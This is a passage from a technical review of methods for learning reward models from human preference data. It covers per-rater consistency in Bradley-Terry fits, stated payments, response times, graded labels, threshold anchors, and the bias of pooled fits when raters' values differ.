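
### Estimating rewards and consistency together

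Write kⱼ for the consistency of rater j. The model is Bradley-Terry with a separate consistency for each rater:

P(rater j picks a over b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−kⱼ(u(a) − u(b))))

The likelihood is the product of these probabilities over every recorded choice, and the estimates are the utilities and consistencies that maximize it. Because the utilities and consistencies multiply each other, the likelihood can have several peaks, and a direct search may stop at the wrong one. Each set is easy to estimate when the other is known. Given the utilities, kⱼ is the only coefficient in an ordinary logistic regression on rater j's choices. Given the consistencies, the utilities come from a Bradley-Terry fit in which each rater's utility gaps are multiplied by that rater's k.

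Algorithms therefore alternate between the two. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *Rank Aggregation via Heterogeneous Thurstone Preference Models*, take a gradient step in each set in turn, and allow either normal or logistic errors. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, replace the gradient steps with exact formulas. For each of a rater's choices, let d be the current utility of the chosen item minus that of the rejected one. The algorithm computes a weight w for the choice from the current estimates and then updates the rater's consistency:

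w = tanh(kd/2) / (2kd)

new k = Σd / (2 Σwd²)

The weight is close to 1/4 for a near tie and falls as kd grows. If the careful rater above makes choices that match the expected frequencies, and the gaps are held at their true values of 1.0 and 0.5, successive updates from a starting guess of k = 1 give 2.09, 2.51 and 2.72, and converge to 3.

The numerator Σd rises each time a rater chooses the item with the higher current score and falls each time they don't, so a rater who agrees with the current scores gets a high consistency. The next step updates the utilities, weighting each comparison by k²w. For near ties, this gives the careful rater nine times the influence of the hasty one.

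As with a single rater, the likelihood depends only on the product of consistency and utility difference, so doubling every consistency and halving every utility difference leaves it unchanged. Shejole and colleagues fix the scale by convention. After each round, they shift the rewards to average zero, rescale them to a root mean square of 1, and rescale the consistencies to compensate. They also allow negative consistencies, for adversaries who tend to choose the worse item. Reversing the sign of every reward and every consistency also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so an analyst needs a further assumption, such as that most raters are honest, to tell which end of the scale is better.

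*Relatively Rational* (2024), a workshop paper, reports a method for estimating the ratios between raters' consistencies without calibration data, assuming that the raters share the same utilities. These ratios are enough to recover the spacing of rewards, because an unknown factor common to all raters only changes the unit. This result is compatible with *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), which warns that nobody can estimate a rater's consistency without a calibration reward, meaning some items whose rewards are already known. That warning holds for absolute consistency, which the method does not recover.

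An analyst can also fix the unit by constraining the form of the utility function. In *The Missing Coefficients*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) tailor a model to one user by inferring how much that user cares about each of several known qualities of a text. They require the weights on these qualities to be non-negative and sum to 1, and they estimate the error scale (their "temperature") separately. Suppose a user's raw coefficients for three qualities are 1.2, 0.6 and 0.2. They sum to 2, so the weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the error scale is 0.5. A user with raw coefficients of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets the same weights but an error scale of 1.

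The constraint recovers the relative importance of the qualities, but Shen and colleagues lose some information about spacing before fitting the model. They divide the differences between two texts by the largest difference, which keeps their pattern but discards their size. The model can then receive the same input for a pair of nearly identical summaries as for a pair of very different ones.

### How well joint estimation performs

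Shejole and colleagues first tested their method on simulated raters, drawing consistencies evenly from −1 to 1. With 100 items and 500 raters, methods that ignored consistency ranked the items poorly whether they had 2,000 comparisons or 100,000, while the joint methods generally ranked them well. This test favours the joint methods because half of the simulated raters tend to choose the worse item, and their choices largely cancel the other raters' when all the comparisons are pooled. When Shejole and colleagues drew consistencies from 0 to 1 instead, the simpler methods came much closer to the joint methods. The joint methods still did better with plentiful data, but did somewhat less well when data were sparse because they had to estimate an extra number for every rater.

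Two sets of human judgements provide a harder test. In one, 4,091 raters judged which of two faces looked older, making about 250,000 comparisons. In the other, 624 raters judged which of two passages was harder to read, making about 11,800 comparisons. The true ages and standard reading levels give the correct orders. Kendall's tau in the table is a rank correlation that equals 1 when two orders are identical and averages 0 when they are unrelated.

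| Method | Faces: pairs in the right order | Faces: Kendall's tau | Passages: pairs in the right order | Passages: Kendall's tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled Bradley-Terry | 79.01% | 0.575 | 68.04% | 0.341 |
| Jin and colleagues (logistic errors) | 79.20% | 0.579 | 69.53% | 0.369 |
| Shejole and colleagues | 79.21% | 0.580 | 69.59% | 0.370 |
| CrowdBT | 79.17% | 0.579 | 70.02% | 0.378 |

On the faces, modelling each rater's consistency raised accuracy by only 0.2 percentage points. One likely reason is that the dataset's collectors had already removed raters who failed on pairs with a large age difference. Shejole and colleagues then added artificial spammers, who chose at random, always favoured one side of the screen, or deliberately reversed their answers. As spammers rose to 44% of all raters, the joint methods stayed far more accurate than the pooled fit. The correction is therefore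 valuable when a workforce contains many careless or hostile raters, but makes little difference to the ranking after screening has removed them.

All of these measures score the order of the items, not the spacing between them. Even the paper's "weighted accuracy" only penalises large ordering errors more heavily. In the example of the hasty and careful raters, the pooled fit gets the order completely right, so it would receive a perfect score. The face data could support a better test. Differences between ages in years are meaningful, so one could check whether the corrected scores track them more closely than the pooled scores do. *Relatively Rational* comes closer to testing utilities for reward modelling. In its experiment, several trainers advised agents on which actions to take, and the agents built policies using the utilities learned from that advice as rewards. Its method outperformed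 approaches that treat the trainers as equally consistent.

*The Missing Coefficients* also tests usefulness more than spacing. After 100 comparisons by each simulated user, language models playing those users preferred the tailored model to an equally weighted one in 92% of decided cases for radiology summaries, 77% for image captions and 64% for stories. In simulations that satisfied the method's assumptions, its 90% intervals contained the true values 89% of the time, even with 10 comparisons. Those intervals were for weights scaled by the temperature, so they don't directly test how well the method separates a user's weights from their error.

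The algorithm's mathematical guarantees are limited. Shejole and colleagues prove that each round ends close to the best solution for that round, and that the whole procedure reaches a stationary point of the likelihood, which may not be the global maximum. The theorem covers rewards between −0.1 and 0.1 and consistencies of at most 1. Under those limits, the best item beats the worst at most 55% of the time. The proof also requires the number of comparisons to grow with the number of raters times the number of items. For the faces dataset, that product is 37 million, about 150 times the number of comparisons. The results on faces suggest that the algorithm may well work far outside these conditions, but that evidence is empirical.

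The result for CrowdBT on the passages raises a separate doubt about whether the consistency model describes raters' errors correctly. CrowdBT, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2013, assumes that a rater follows Bradley-Terry with some fixed probability and otherwise follows it in reverse. A rater who is 90% reliable therefore picks the better item at most 90% of the time, however large the gap. Under the consistency model, the same rater's error rate would approach zero as the gap grew. The survey of human feedback describes a similar assumption from early reward modelling, that raters choose at random in 10% of cases. Such lapses flatten the top of the scale, so an analyst who mistakes them for low consistency will misjudge the largest gaps.

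Other methods don't model the numerical gap between utilities. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) models each rater with a three-by-three table that gives the probability of each reported label for each correct label. The method alternates between inferring the correct labels and updating the tables. This can capture habits that a single consistency parameter cannot, such as calling too many pairs a tie, but it produces only a cleaner set of labels, so the spacing between utilities has to be estimated separately.

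### What the correction requires

The method works only if the raters share the same utilities. The update for k treats every disagreement with the current scores as error, so a careful rater with unusual values looks like a careless one and loses influence. Economists have models in which raters differ in both values and error, such as the one in *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model*, but whether choices can separate these two differences is another question.

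The raters' items must also overlap. Suppose the hasty rater judges only the pair with a gap of 1.0 and the careful rater only the pair with a gap of 0.5. Their log-odds are 1 and 1.5, so a pooled fit gets the order of the gaps wrong. A joint fit can't correct this, because equal consistencies with gaps of 1 and 1.5 would explain the choices just as well. If both raters judge the same pair, the ratio of their log-odds on it gives the ratio of their consistencies. A second shared pair tests whether that ratio holds, just as K attributes gave Swait and Louviere K − 1 degrees of freedom.

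Overlap can be indirect, through a chain of raters or through features that different texts share, which matters for reward models because most pairs get a single label. But if a developer sends all the medical questions to one team and all the poetry to another, shared features won't help much, and a sloppy medical team will make medical answers look closer in value than they are. Assigning pairs at random is a simple safeguard, and Shejole and colleagues assume it in their proof. Their method estimates a separate reward for every item. AI developers would need a version that learns from the features of items, which Shejole and colleagues leave to future work.

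Finally, each rater's error scale has to stay constant or change in ways the analyst has recorded, and there are good reasons to doubt that it does. *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a Dutch study, lets the error variance depend on the type of question and its place in the sequence, since people may tire or learn as they go. Hensher and Louviere let it differ between modes of transport, and concluded that forcing it to be equal exaggerates how strongly commuters respond to times and costs. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) treats a rater's consistency as dependent on the context of each comparison, so it should be lower where a cognitive bias is likely to distort the rater's judgement.

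An analyst can handle some of this by estimating several consistencies for each rater, such as one for the start of a session and another for the end. This requires the same kind of overlap as before, so some of the same pairs, or pairs with similar features, must appear in both halves of the session. The approach fails if the error scale depends on the content of the pair, as when a rater finds medical answers harder to judge than spelling, because every comparison of medical answers then includes the extra error.

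## The case for measuring strength of preference directly

Choices alone can't distinguish pairs that are hard to judge from pairs that are close in value, so supporters of the third position want to measure how strongly a rater prefers one answer to another, either instead of collecting choices or alongside them. Whitfill and Slocum ask raters to express that strength as a sum of money. Other researchers time the raters' choices, ask them to grade the strength of each preference, or ask whether an answer on its own passes a stated threshold.

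### Why ordinal labels are not enough

Whitfill and Slocum prove that ordinal comparisons can't always identify the most preferred feasible model. Their theorem assumes a developer whose preferences over whole models satisfy four standard axioms: the developer can compare any two models, the comparisons are transitive, preferences are continuous, and mixing two models with the same third model doesn't reverse the preference between them.

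The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose model 1 gives the better answer to a medical question, model 2 writes the better poem, and they are otherwise identical. One developer cares more about the medical question and prefers model 1 overall, while another cares more about the poem and prefers model 2. The developers agree on which answer and which poem are better, so their ordinal labels are identical. An algorithm that receives identical data must return the same model to both developers, so one of them gets the model they like less, however many labels of this kind they collect.

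The axioms also imply that a model's value is the sum, over all prompts, of the average reward of its answers. The missing information is therefore the size of each improvement.

This proof assumes that every label correctly reports the developer's preference, so it does not cover labels whose errors carry information. Suppose both developers follow the Bradley-Terry model with an error scale of 1. The first has a utility gap of 2 between the medical answers and 1 between the poems, and the second has the reverse. The first developer then picks the better medical answer 88% of the time and the better poem 73% of the time, while the second developer's frequencies are reversed. An algorithm with enough comparisons could tell the developers apart. The theorem therefore rules out using error-free comparisons to weigh prompts against each other, but it does not rule out recovering the scale from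 choice frequencies. Whitfill and Slocum argue against that second method separately, on the grounds that two choices can be equally close to certain and yet differ greatly in importance.

### Asking raters what they would pay

The alternative is to ask for the largest amount that the rater would happily spend to get the better answer instead of the worse one. At any higher price, the rater would rather keep the money. If w is the stated payment for moving from answer y to answer y′ on prompt x, training chooses the reward function r that minimises

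sum of (r(x, y′) − r(x, y) − w)²

For a single pair, the gap that minimises this loss is the average of the stated payments. A rater who says $4, $5 and $9 on three occasions produces a gap of 6, and so does a rater who says $6 each time. Inconsistency makes the estimate less precise but doesn't shrink it, provided the errors average out to zero. This is an advantage over using choice frequencies, because it doesn't require assuming a shape for the errors or estimating their scale.

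Whitfill and Slocum prove that this method always finds the most preferred feasible model if it has payments for every pair. They assume that the payments are accurate and that an extra dollar is worth the same to a rater however much the rater has already spent.

They then hired five raters, a mix of undergraduates and freelancers, who gave more than 25,000 judgements on pairs of answers from two public collections of chatbot conversations. The raters reported that stating a payment took roughly 6–10% longer than only choosing. One rater's payment was 6.34 for a full answer to a question about data structures over a spreadsheet error message. For a question about the phrase "nuclear family", the payment was only 0.13, because both answers were accurate and one was just more formal and informative.

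One weakness of the payments is that raters only stated them and never handed over any money. Whitfill and Slocum reply that experiments often find no major difference between stated and real payments. Exaggeration would matter if raters exaggerated more for serious topics than for trivial ones, but not if they exaggerated everything by the same factor, since that would only change the unit. Another weakness is that some of the labels weren't sums of money, because raters sometimes gave values relative to a reference improvement that counted as 1.

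The raters also often disagreed. They agreed about 67% of the time on a small set of shared examples, and each training example has a payment from only one rater. A dollar may mean different things to different people, and Whitfill and Slocum try to reduce this problem by dividing each rater's payments by their standard deviation. But the results then depend on the size of each rater's errors. Suppose two raters have the same true values, with a standard deviation of 1, but only the second adds random errors, also with a standard deviation of 1. The second rater's payments then have a standard deviation of about 1.41, and dividing by it shrinks that rater's values by 29% relative to the first rater's.

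### Do the payments measure strength?

A model trained on payments predicted held-out payments with 55.92% lower squared error than a model trained on choices. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that payments contain information that Bradley-Terry doesn't extract from choices. The result shows that the payments aren't pure noise, since training on noise wouldn't help to predict new payments. But it is an unfair comparison of the two methods, because only the model trained on payments was trained to minimise this error.

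The measure also penalises a model for using a different unit. Suppose two payments are 1 and 2. A model that predicts 3 and 6 gets the ratio right but has an average squared error of 10, while a model that predicts 0 for both has an error of 2.5. Whitfill and Slocum rescaled the payments to match the spread of Bradley-Terry rewards, which should reduce this problem, but the correlation between predicted and stated gaps would have been a better test.

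They also claim that Bradley-Terry implies a logistic distribution of values across the dataset, and they count the payments' sharper peak and thinner tails as evidence against the model. This is a mistake, because the logistic curve in Bradley-Terry describes the errors in judging a single pair. The model makes no assumption about how the true gaps vary from pair to pair, which depends on which answers the developer collected. If half the pairs had a gap of 1 and the other half a gap of 5, the payments would cluster around two values, and Bradley-Terry could still describe every choice perfectly. Even if the payments contained the same logistic errors as the choices, their distribution would be a blend of logistic curves with different centres, which needn't be logistic. A relevant test would check whether, for pairs that many raters have judged, the log-odds of their choices rise in proportion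 to the stated payments.

### Training on payments

Whitfill and Slocum ran three experiments comparing ordinary direct preference optimisation, trained on choices, with a version trained on payments. In the first, raters saw two models that differed on three prompts. They chose and priced the better answer to each prompt, then said which model they preferred overall. Training adjusted only how often a blended model answers like the first model. A method succeeded if it gave more weight to a model that the rater liked at least as much as the other. Training on payments succeeded in 90.27% of 401 cases, and training on choices in 83.29%.

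If each model has one fixed answer to each prompt, training on choices favours the model that wins on more prompts, and training on payments favours the model whose wins are worth more in total. The two methods picked different models in only 48 cases. The reported success rates imply that payments alone were right in 32 of these, choices alone in 4, and the rater had no overall preference in the other 12. When one model wins more often but the other's wins are worth more in total, raters evidently prefer the model with the higher total.

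This is the most convincing of the three experiments because it checks the payments against a separate judgement. But a rater who has just priced three answers may simply add up the prices when asked for an overall verdict. Whitfill and Slocum also tried several designs in a pilot and expanded one that looked promising, which tends to inflate an effect. Finally, strength of preference could not be inferred from how often raters chose each answer, so the experiment compares payments with ordinal labels alone rather than with a well-estimated Bradley-Terry scale.

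The second experiment used an existing reward model as a stand-in for human values. One language model learned from the exact reward gap for each pair, and the other only from its sign. The first model's average reward was 50% higher, and the advantage was largest on pairs with big gaps. But these labels contain no errors, so a Bradley-Terry fit has no error frequencies to learn from. Like the theorem, the experiment compares perfect strength data with perfect ordinal data.

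In the third experiment, the language models learned from the real judgements.

| Measure | Trained on choices | Trained on payments |
|---|---|---|
| Favours the answer the rater preferred | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| The same, weighted by stated payment | 52.8% | 56.7% |
| The same, weighted by importance as judged by an AI model | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| The same, only pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
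| The same, only pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins against GPT-4 on the Arena-Hard benchmark | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, since training on payments does better on substance and worse on style. But both models are close to guessing on the first measure, and the second again favors one model by testing it on what it was trained to predict. The Arena-Hard result is more informative because it doesn't depend on payments. Whitfill and Slocum describe it as almost 55% more wins, but the gain is 2.1 percentage points, the model still loses or ties about 94% of the time, and they give no margin of error. The payment-trained model's score on the first measure also ranged from 34% to 65% across three strengths of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. It did at least as well as the choice-trained model in every setting, but a difference of a few points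 is hard to trust when scores vary that much.

### What response times add to choices

Developers can also record how long a rater takes to choose, which requires no extra effort from the rater. Psychologists have known for decades that people choose faster when the options are further apart. This holds for questions with a right answer, such as which of two numbers is larger, and for matters of taste, such as favourite colours. A quick choice therefore suggests a large difference in utility, although raters may also choose quickly when the difference is trivial but obvious.

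*Time Will Tell* (Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer, 2018; journal version 2021) shows how much this regularity can replace assumptions about errors. It begins with a problem for any model of choice frequencies. Suppose the momentary difference in utility between x and y is +1 on 70% of occasions and −3 on the other 30%. The person chooses x 70% of the time, but the average difference is −0.2, so y has the higher utility. Bradley-Terry would get even the order wrong, because it assumes errors are symmetric.

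The response times reveal the problem. The person chooses y only when y is far ahead, so the choices of y are fast and the choices of x are slow. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues assume only that response time falls as the momentary difference grows. Let p be the frequency of choosing x, and let Fx(t) and Fy(t) be the shares of x choices and of y choices that the person has made by time t. They prove that x has at least as high a utility as y if

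Fy(t) ≤ p/(1 − p) × Fx(t) at every time t

Multiplying both sides by 1 − p makes the condition easier to interpret. Whatever time limit we set for each trial, x must be chosen at least as often as y within it. The example fails this test because all the early choices are of y. If errors are symmetric, as in Bradley-Terry, the condition always holds for the better option, so an analyst who believes in that model loses nothing by using the test.

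A second theorem, about strength of preference, assumes that errors are symmetric but allows their spread to differ from pair to pair. Suppose someone picks z over x 80% of the time and z over y 60% of the time. Under Bradley-Terry, z is further ahead of x than of y. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues look at the response times when z is chosen and compare the times at percentile (1 − p)/p, where p is the share of choices that went to z. This is the 25th percentile for the first pair and the 67th for the second. If these times are 3 seconds and 2 seconds, the shorter time indicates that z is further ahead of y than of x, so the person should prefer x to y.

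The choice of percentile follows from symmetry. Let d be the utility gap in favour of z. The momentary difference is distributed symmetrically around d, so it exceeds 2d as often as it falls below 0, which is on a share 1 − p of trials. The trials above 2d are those on which the person chooses z fastest, and they make up (1 − p)/p of all choices of z. The slowest of them gives the response time at a momentary difference of 2d, which gets shorter as d grows, whatever the spread of the errors. The mean or the median would not work, because each also depends on that spread.

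Using response times would solve the problem of medical answers being harder to judge than spelling, if the method could be applied. But it requires utility difference to relate to response speed in the same way for every pair, and medical answers may take longer to read. It also requires many timed choices for each pair, and reward modelling datasets usually have only one.

### Estimating rewards from response times

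A drift-diffusion model describes how the choice and its timing arise together. The rater accumulates evidence from moment to moment. On average, the evidence moves towards the better option at a speed equal to the utility difference d, but random noise pushes it back and forth. The rater chooses as soon as the total reaches a barrier, at +a for the first option or −a for the second. A higher barrier means a more cautious rater. The model gives

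P(first option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ad))

average time = (a/d) × tanh(ad)

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 towards 1 as its argument grows. The first formula is Bradley-Terry with a consistency of 2a. With a = 1, the two formulas give these values:

| Utility difference | Frequency of choosing the better option | Average decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 73% | 0.92 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 |
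| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 |

When the utility difference is large, increasing it further barely changes the choice frequency, but the decision time keeps falling in inverse proportion to the difference. The decision time halves when the difference goes from 2 to 4, while telling the two apart by choices alone means counting rare errors, which occur about once in 3,000 choices at a difference of 4.

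Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, build a training method on this. Code the choice Y as +1 for the first option and −1 for the second. Dividing the average of Y by the average time gives d/a, the utility difference in units of the barrier. With one label per pair, nobody can observe those averages, so a network has to estimate the expected time for each pair, and its mistakes would carry over into the rewards. With a = 1, their loss reduces this problem by first fitting a rough reward gap r₀ and a rough expected time t₀, and then choosing the final reward gap r to minimise the average of

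(Y − (T − t₀) × r₀ − r × t₀)²

where T is the observed time. Suppose the true gap is 1, so that the average of Y and the expected time are both 0.76, and the estimate t₀ is 10% too high. Simply dividing the average choice by the estimated time gives a gap of 0.91. If the rough reward gap r₀ is also 10% too high, the new loss gives 1.01. The middle term compensates for most of the error in t₀, and what remains depends on the product of the two errors.

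Sawarni and colleagues prove that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the variance of an estimate based on choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the rewards, while the variance of their estimate, which also uses response times, grows only polynomially. In a simulation with 2,000 pairs, they compared the methods at different barrier heights. Using response times cut the squared error in the rewards from 13.1 to 9.3 at the lowest barrier and from 20.2 to 10.1 at the highest. The value lost by picking worse options fell by less, 15% and 18%, which makes sense because picking requires only the right order. They found similar advantages on about 500,000 pairs of AI-generated images, but they simulated both the choices and the response times with the same drift-diffusion model that the method assumes. The experiments therefore show how much response times would help if the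 model were true, but don't test whether it is.

The method doesn't handle raters of different speeds, because it assumes that everyone shares the same barrier or that the recorded features account for any differences. If a hasty rater has a barrier of a = 1, a cautious rater has a barrier of a = 2, and both have a utility gap of d = 1, the ratio d/a is 1 for the hasty rater and 0.5 for the cautious one, so the cautious rater seems to care less. With choices alone, the cautious rater seems to care more, since the log-odds are 2 for the hasty rater and 4 for the cautious one. An analyst with enough data on each rater could combine the two measures by multiplying half the log-odds by d/a, which gives d², or 1 for both raters.

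This would separate caution from strength of preference, but it wouldn't determine the unit of the utility scale. The formulas assume that the noise in the evidence is equally large for everyone. A rater whose noise, barrier and utility gap were all twice another's would make the same choices at the same speeds. So we still can't tell from choices and response times whether one rater cares more than another or has less noisy evidence.

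The recorded time also includes the time raters spend reading the options. Sawarni and colleagues treat this reading time as known and prove that small errors in estimating it do little harm. But for two long chatbot answers, reading could well take up most of the recorded time, and it varies with the length and difficulty of the text.

### Ranking response times within each rater

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses only the order of decision times, without modelling the times themselves. It groups the comparisons by rater and sorts each group from the fastest choice to the slowest. A rater who takes twice as long over everything produces the same order, so differences in overall speed don't affect the ranking. If developers suspect that something else, such as text length, also affects the times, they can use it to divide the comparisons into smaller groups.

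Training then looks for rewards that reproduce these rankings. The method adds an item with a fixed strength of 0 to the bottom of each list and treats the ranking as a series of choices. The comparison at the top wins against everything below it, the next one wins against what is left, and so on, with probabilities proportional to the exponential of the predicted reward gap. Suppose a rater made one quick choice and one slow one, and the model predicts gaps of 1.7 and 0.5 for them. The probability of the observed ranking is

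e^1.7 / (e^1.7 + e^0.5 + 1) × e^0.5 / (e^0.5 + 1) = 0.42

If the model had predicted 0.5 for the quick choice and 1.7 for the slow one, the probability would be only 0.17, so training pushes the model to predict larger gaps for quicker choices. Under Bradley-Terry, both predictions would be equally good. With a single comparison in the list, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry, so developers can mix timed and untimed data.

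To evaluate the result, Kaufmann and colleagues introduce a measure of spacing, the correlation between the absolute values of the true and predicted utility differences. Rank correlations, such as those in the tests on faces and reading passages, can't measure spacing. In simulations with raters of different speeds, the method matched Bradley-Terry with 61–83% as much data. Another method, which predicted response times from an assumed formula, did worse than Bradley-Terry because it ignored the raters' different speeds.

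The results on real text are less encouraging. Kaufmann and colleagues found that real response times did not improve the reward model on MultiPref, a dataset of chatbot answers compared by 227 raters, with four raters per comparison. They suggest that the extra questions raters had to answer about each pair, including the reasons for their choice, may have obscured the link between response time and strength of preference. That is plausible, but the evidence for using response times in reward modelling still comes from simulations.

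Agreement among the four raters worked better. Ranking comparisons by how many raters agreed raised accuracy on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark for reward models, by 3.0 percentage points over Bradley-Terry, and matched Bradley-Terry's final performance there with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement among raters is a choice frequency, so the strength signal that helped in this experiment is the one the first position already uses, measured with four choices per pair instead of one.

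### Graded preference labels

Letting raters grade their preferences is cheaper than using money or timing. HelpSteer2-Preference, a dataset from Nvidia, records each judgement as a signed score. The sign shows which answer the rater prefers, and the magnitude shows how strongly. In MultiPref, raters say whether an answer is slightly or clearly better.

Such grades only rank preferences by strength. Whitfill and Slocum object that nothing makes a 5 on such a scale five times as good as a 1, which is true of any one label. But ranking preferences by strength gives more information than ranking answers. As with Debreu's theorem, if the ranking covers enough pairs, only one spacing of the utilities fits it, up to the choice of zero and unit. In practice, raters use the grades inconsistently, and having only two or three grades leaves many ties. When Kaufmann and colleagues used the grades "slightly"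 and "clearly" to rank each rater's comparisons in MultiPref, accuracy on RewardBench 2 rose by 0.6 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.41).

### Two thresholds for each answer

Another approach is to ask about each answer separately. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) use a version of Thurstone's model in which an answer's utility varies between judgements around a mean r, with its own standard deviation s. They want to recover r and s for every answer. The standard deviation would show where raters disagree. A Bradley-Terry model can express that disagreement only by shrinking the gap between two rewards.

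Fang and colleagues first show that comparisons don't determine the zero or unit of the utility scale, as in any choice model, which is harmless in training. They found a more serious problem in practice. When they trained a model on comparisons alone to estimate a mean and standard deviation for each answer's utility, the two estimates were strongly correlated, which suggests that the model hadn't separated an answer's quality from the disagreement about it.

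Their solution uses two anchors, such as "acceptable" and "good", at fixed utilities τ₁ and τ₂. Raters say whether each answer reaches each of them. One anchor wouldn't be enough. If 84% of judgements place an answer above a threshold of 0, its mean is one standard deviation above 0, but that could be a mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1, or a mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 2. A second threshold settles it. Let z₁ and z₂ be the numbers of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds each threshold, read from a table of the normal curve. Then

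s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = τ₁ + s × z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1. If 84% of judgements place an answer above the first threshold and 50% place it above the second, then z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so the mean and standard deviation are both 1. If 98% of judgements place another answer above the first threshold and 50% place it above the second, then z₁ is about 2, so the mean is still 1 but the standard deviation is 0.5.

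Because each answer gets its own standard deviation s, the error scale can vary with the content. If medical answers are harder to judge than spelling, their standard deviations increase while their means stay the same. Choices alone could not separate these two quantities. But the method requires "good" to mean the same level of utility for every prompt. If raters judge poems by the standards of poems and diagnoses by the standards of diagnoses, each kind of prompt would have its own unit. And if raters place the thresholds differently, the model counts their disagreement about the word "good" as variation in the answer's value.

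Fang and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated training examples with known means and standard deviations, and repeated the test with 20 random seeds. The two-anchor model recovered both quantities and predicted preferences more accurately than Bradley-Terry or the same model without anchors. Its results improved as more answers received anchor labels. Corrupting up to 40% of those labels made the results worse, but they remained clearly better than without anchors. As with the simulated response times, the data came from the model the method assumes, including the same thresholds for everyone.

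In the tests on real preference data, Fang and colleagues used an existing reward model or an AI judge, not people, to score each answer, and placed the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. On MultiPref, anchors from the existing reward model raised a mid-sized model's accuracy on RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, from 71.7% with Bradley-Terry to 82.1%. But the reward model that supplied the anchors scores 93.1% on the same benchmark, so the gain may come from copying a better model rather than from identifying the variance. Copying can't explain every result, because a model trained on another dataset reached 83.8% with anchors from an AI judge that scores 81.7%. A fairer comparison would have given the Bradley-Terry model access to the same scores.

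The AI-generated anchors also don't directly measure human disagreement. Each source gives an answer one score, and so one pass or fail result at each threshold, but the formulas for r and s need the share of judgements that pass. The network has to infer that share from how the results vary among similar answers, so the standard deviations it learns from the anchors may reflect the quirks of the scoring model more than the spread of people's opinions.

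## The case for recovering only the order of average values

When raters value different things, no single utility scale describes them all, however well a developer measures each rater's errors or strength of preference. A reward model still has to give every answer one score, and the usual target is the average of the raters' utilities. Aouad and colleagues defend the fourth position, which holds that a pooled fit misstates this average and that a developer should aim only to learn which of two answers has the higher average utility.

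Choices leave few alternatives to the average as a target. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, note that each group's choices fix its utilities only up to an added constant. A rule such as helping the worst-off group depends on those constants. Adding 10 to one group's utilities changes nobody's choices, but it can make another group the worst-off. Shirali and colleagues prove that, under weak conditions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities avoid this problem. They weight people equally because any other weighting would need a strong justification.

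### What a pooled fit computes when values differ

Suppose that 70% of raters gain 1 from a new answer compared with an old one, that the other 30% lose 3, and that everyone's error scale is 1. The average gain is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the old answer is better on average. Raters who gain choose the new answer 73.1% of the time, and raters who lose choose it 4.7% of the time. Its share of all choices is

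0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 0.526

A pooled fit converts this share into a reward gap of ln(0.526/0.474), or 0.10, in favour of the new answer.

If the 30% lose 100 instead of 3, the average gain falls to −29.3, but the new answer's share only falls to 0.512, because those raters already rejected it almost every time. Aouad and colleagues use a general version of this example to show that a pooled fit can cause an arbitrarily large loss of average utility.

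They also work out which raters lose influence when utility is a weighted sum of an answer's features. Each rater has their own weights, and the target is the average of those weights. Let X be the difference in features between the two answers in a pair. Minimising the cross-entropy loss makes the predictions match the data in the following sense:

average of X × (predicted probability) = average of X × (observed share)

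If X follows a normal distribution centred on zero, a standard identity called Stein's lemma turns each side into a set of weights multiplied by the average slope of the logistic curve. The slope at a choice probability p is p(1−p), so

pooled weights ∝ average over raters of (v × the rater's weights)

where v is the average of p(1−p) over the pairs. This is the variance of the rater's choices. It is 0.25 for someone who is torn on every pair and close to zero for someone who is nearly always certain. The pooled fit therefore gives decisive raters less influence, and in the limit it ignores the people who care most.

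For example, suppose half the raters give accuracy a weight of 2 and friendliness a weight of −1, while the other half give accuracy 0 and friendliness 1. The average weights are 1 for accuracy and 0 for friendliness. If the differences in the two features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1, v is 0.14 for the first half and 0.21 for the second, and the pooled weights are in the ratio 1 to 0.23. A reward model with these weights would give a higher score to an answer that is 0.1 less accurate but 1 friendlier, even though its average value to the raters is 0.1 lower.

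Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe what a pooled fit does without assuming weighted sums. If the developer draws pairs uniformly, the fit ranks answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by its average share of choices against the others. To see why, consider raising the reward of answer a slightly. At the minimum of the loss this makes no difference, which requires

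sum over b of predicted P(a over b) = sum over b of the observed share choosing a over b

The right-hand side is a's Borda count multiplied by the number of opponents. If a has a higher reward than c, the model predicts that a does better than c against every opponent, so a must also have the higher Borda count.

An example from Shirali and colleagues, with two equally large groups of raters, shows how this can go wrong.

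| Answer | Utility for group A | Utility for group B | Average utility | Average share of choices won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 3 | 4.5 | 53.6% |
| 2 | 1 | 9 | 5.0 | 51.1% |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4.0 | 45.2% |

Answer 2 has the highest average utility, and a narrow majority of choices favour it over each of the other two. The pooled fit still ranks answer 1 first, because answer 1 is chosen over answer 3 more often than answer 2 is (57.5% compared with 52.0%). Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the pooled fit can get the order wrong even when most choices in every pair favour the answer with the higher average utility.

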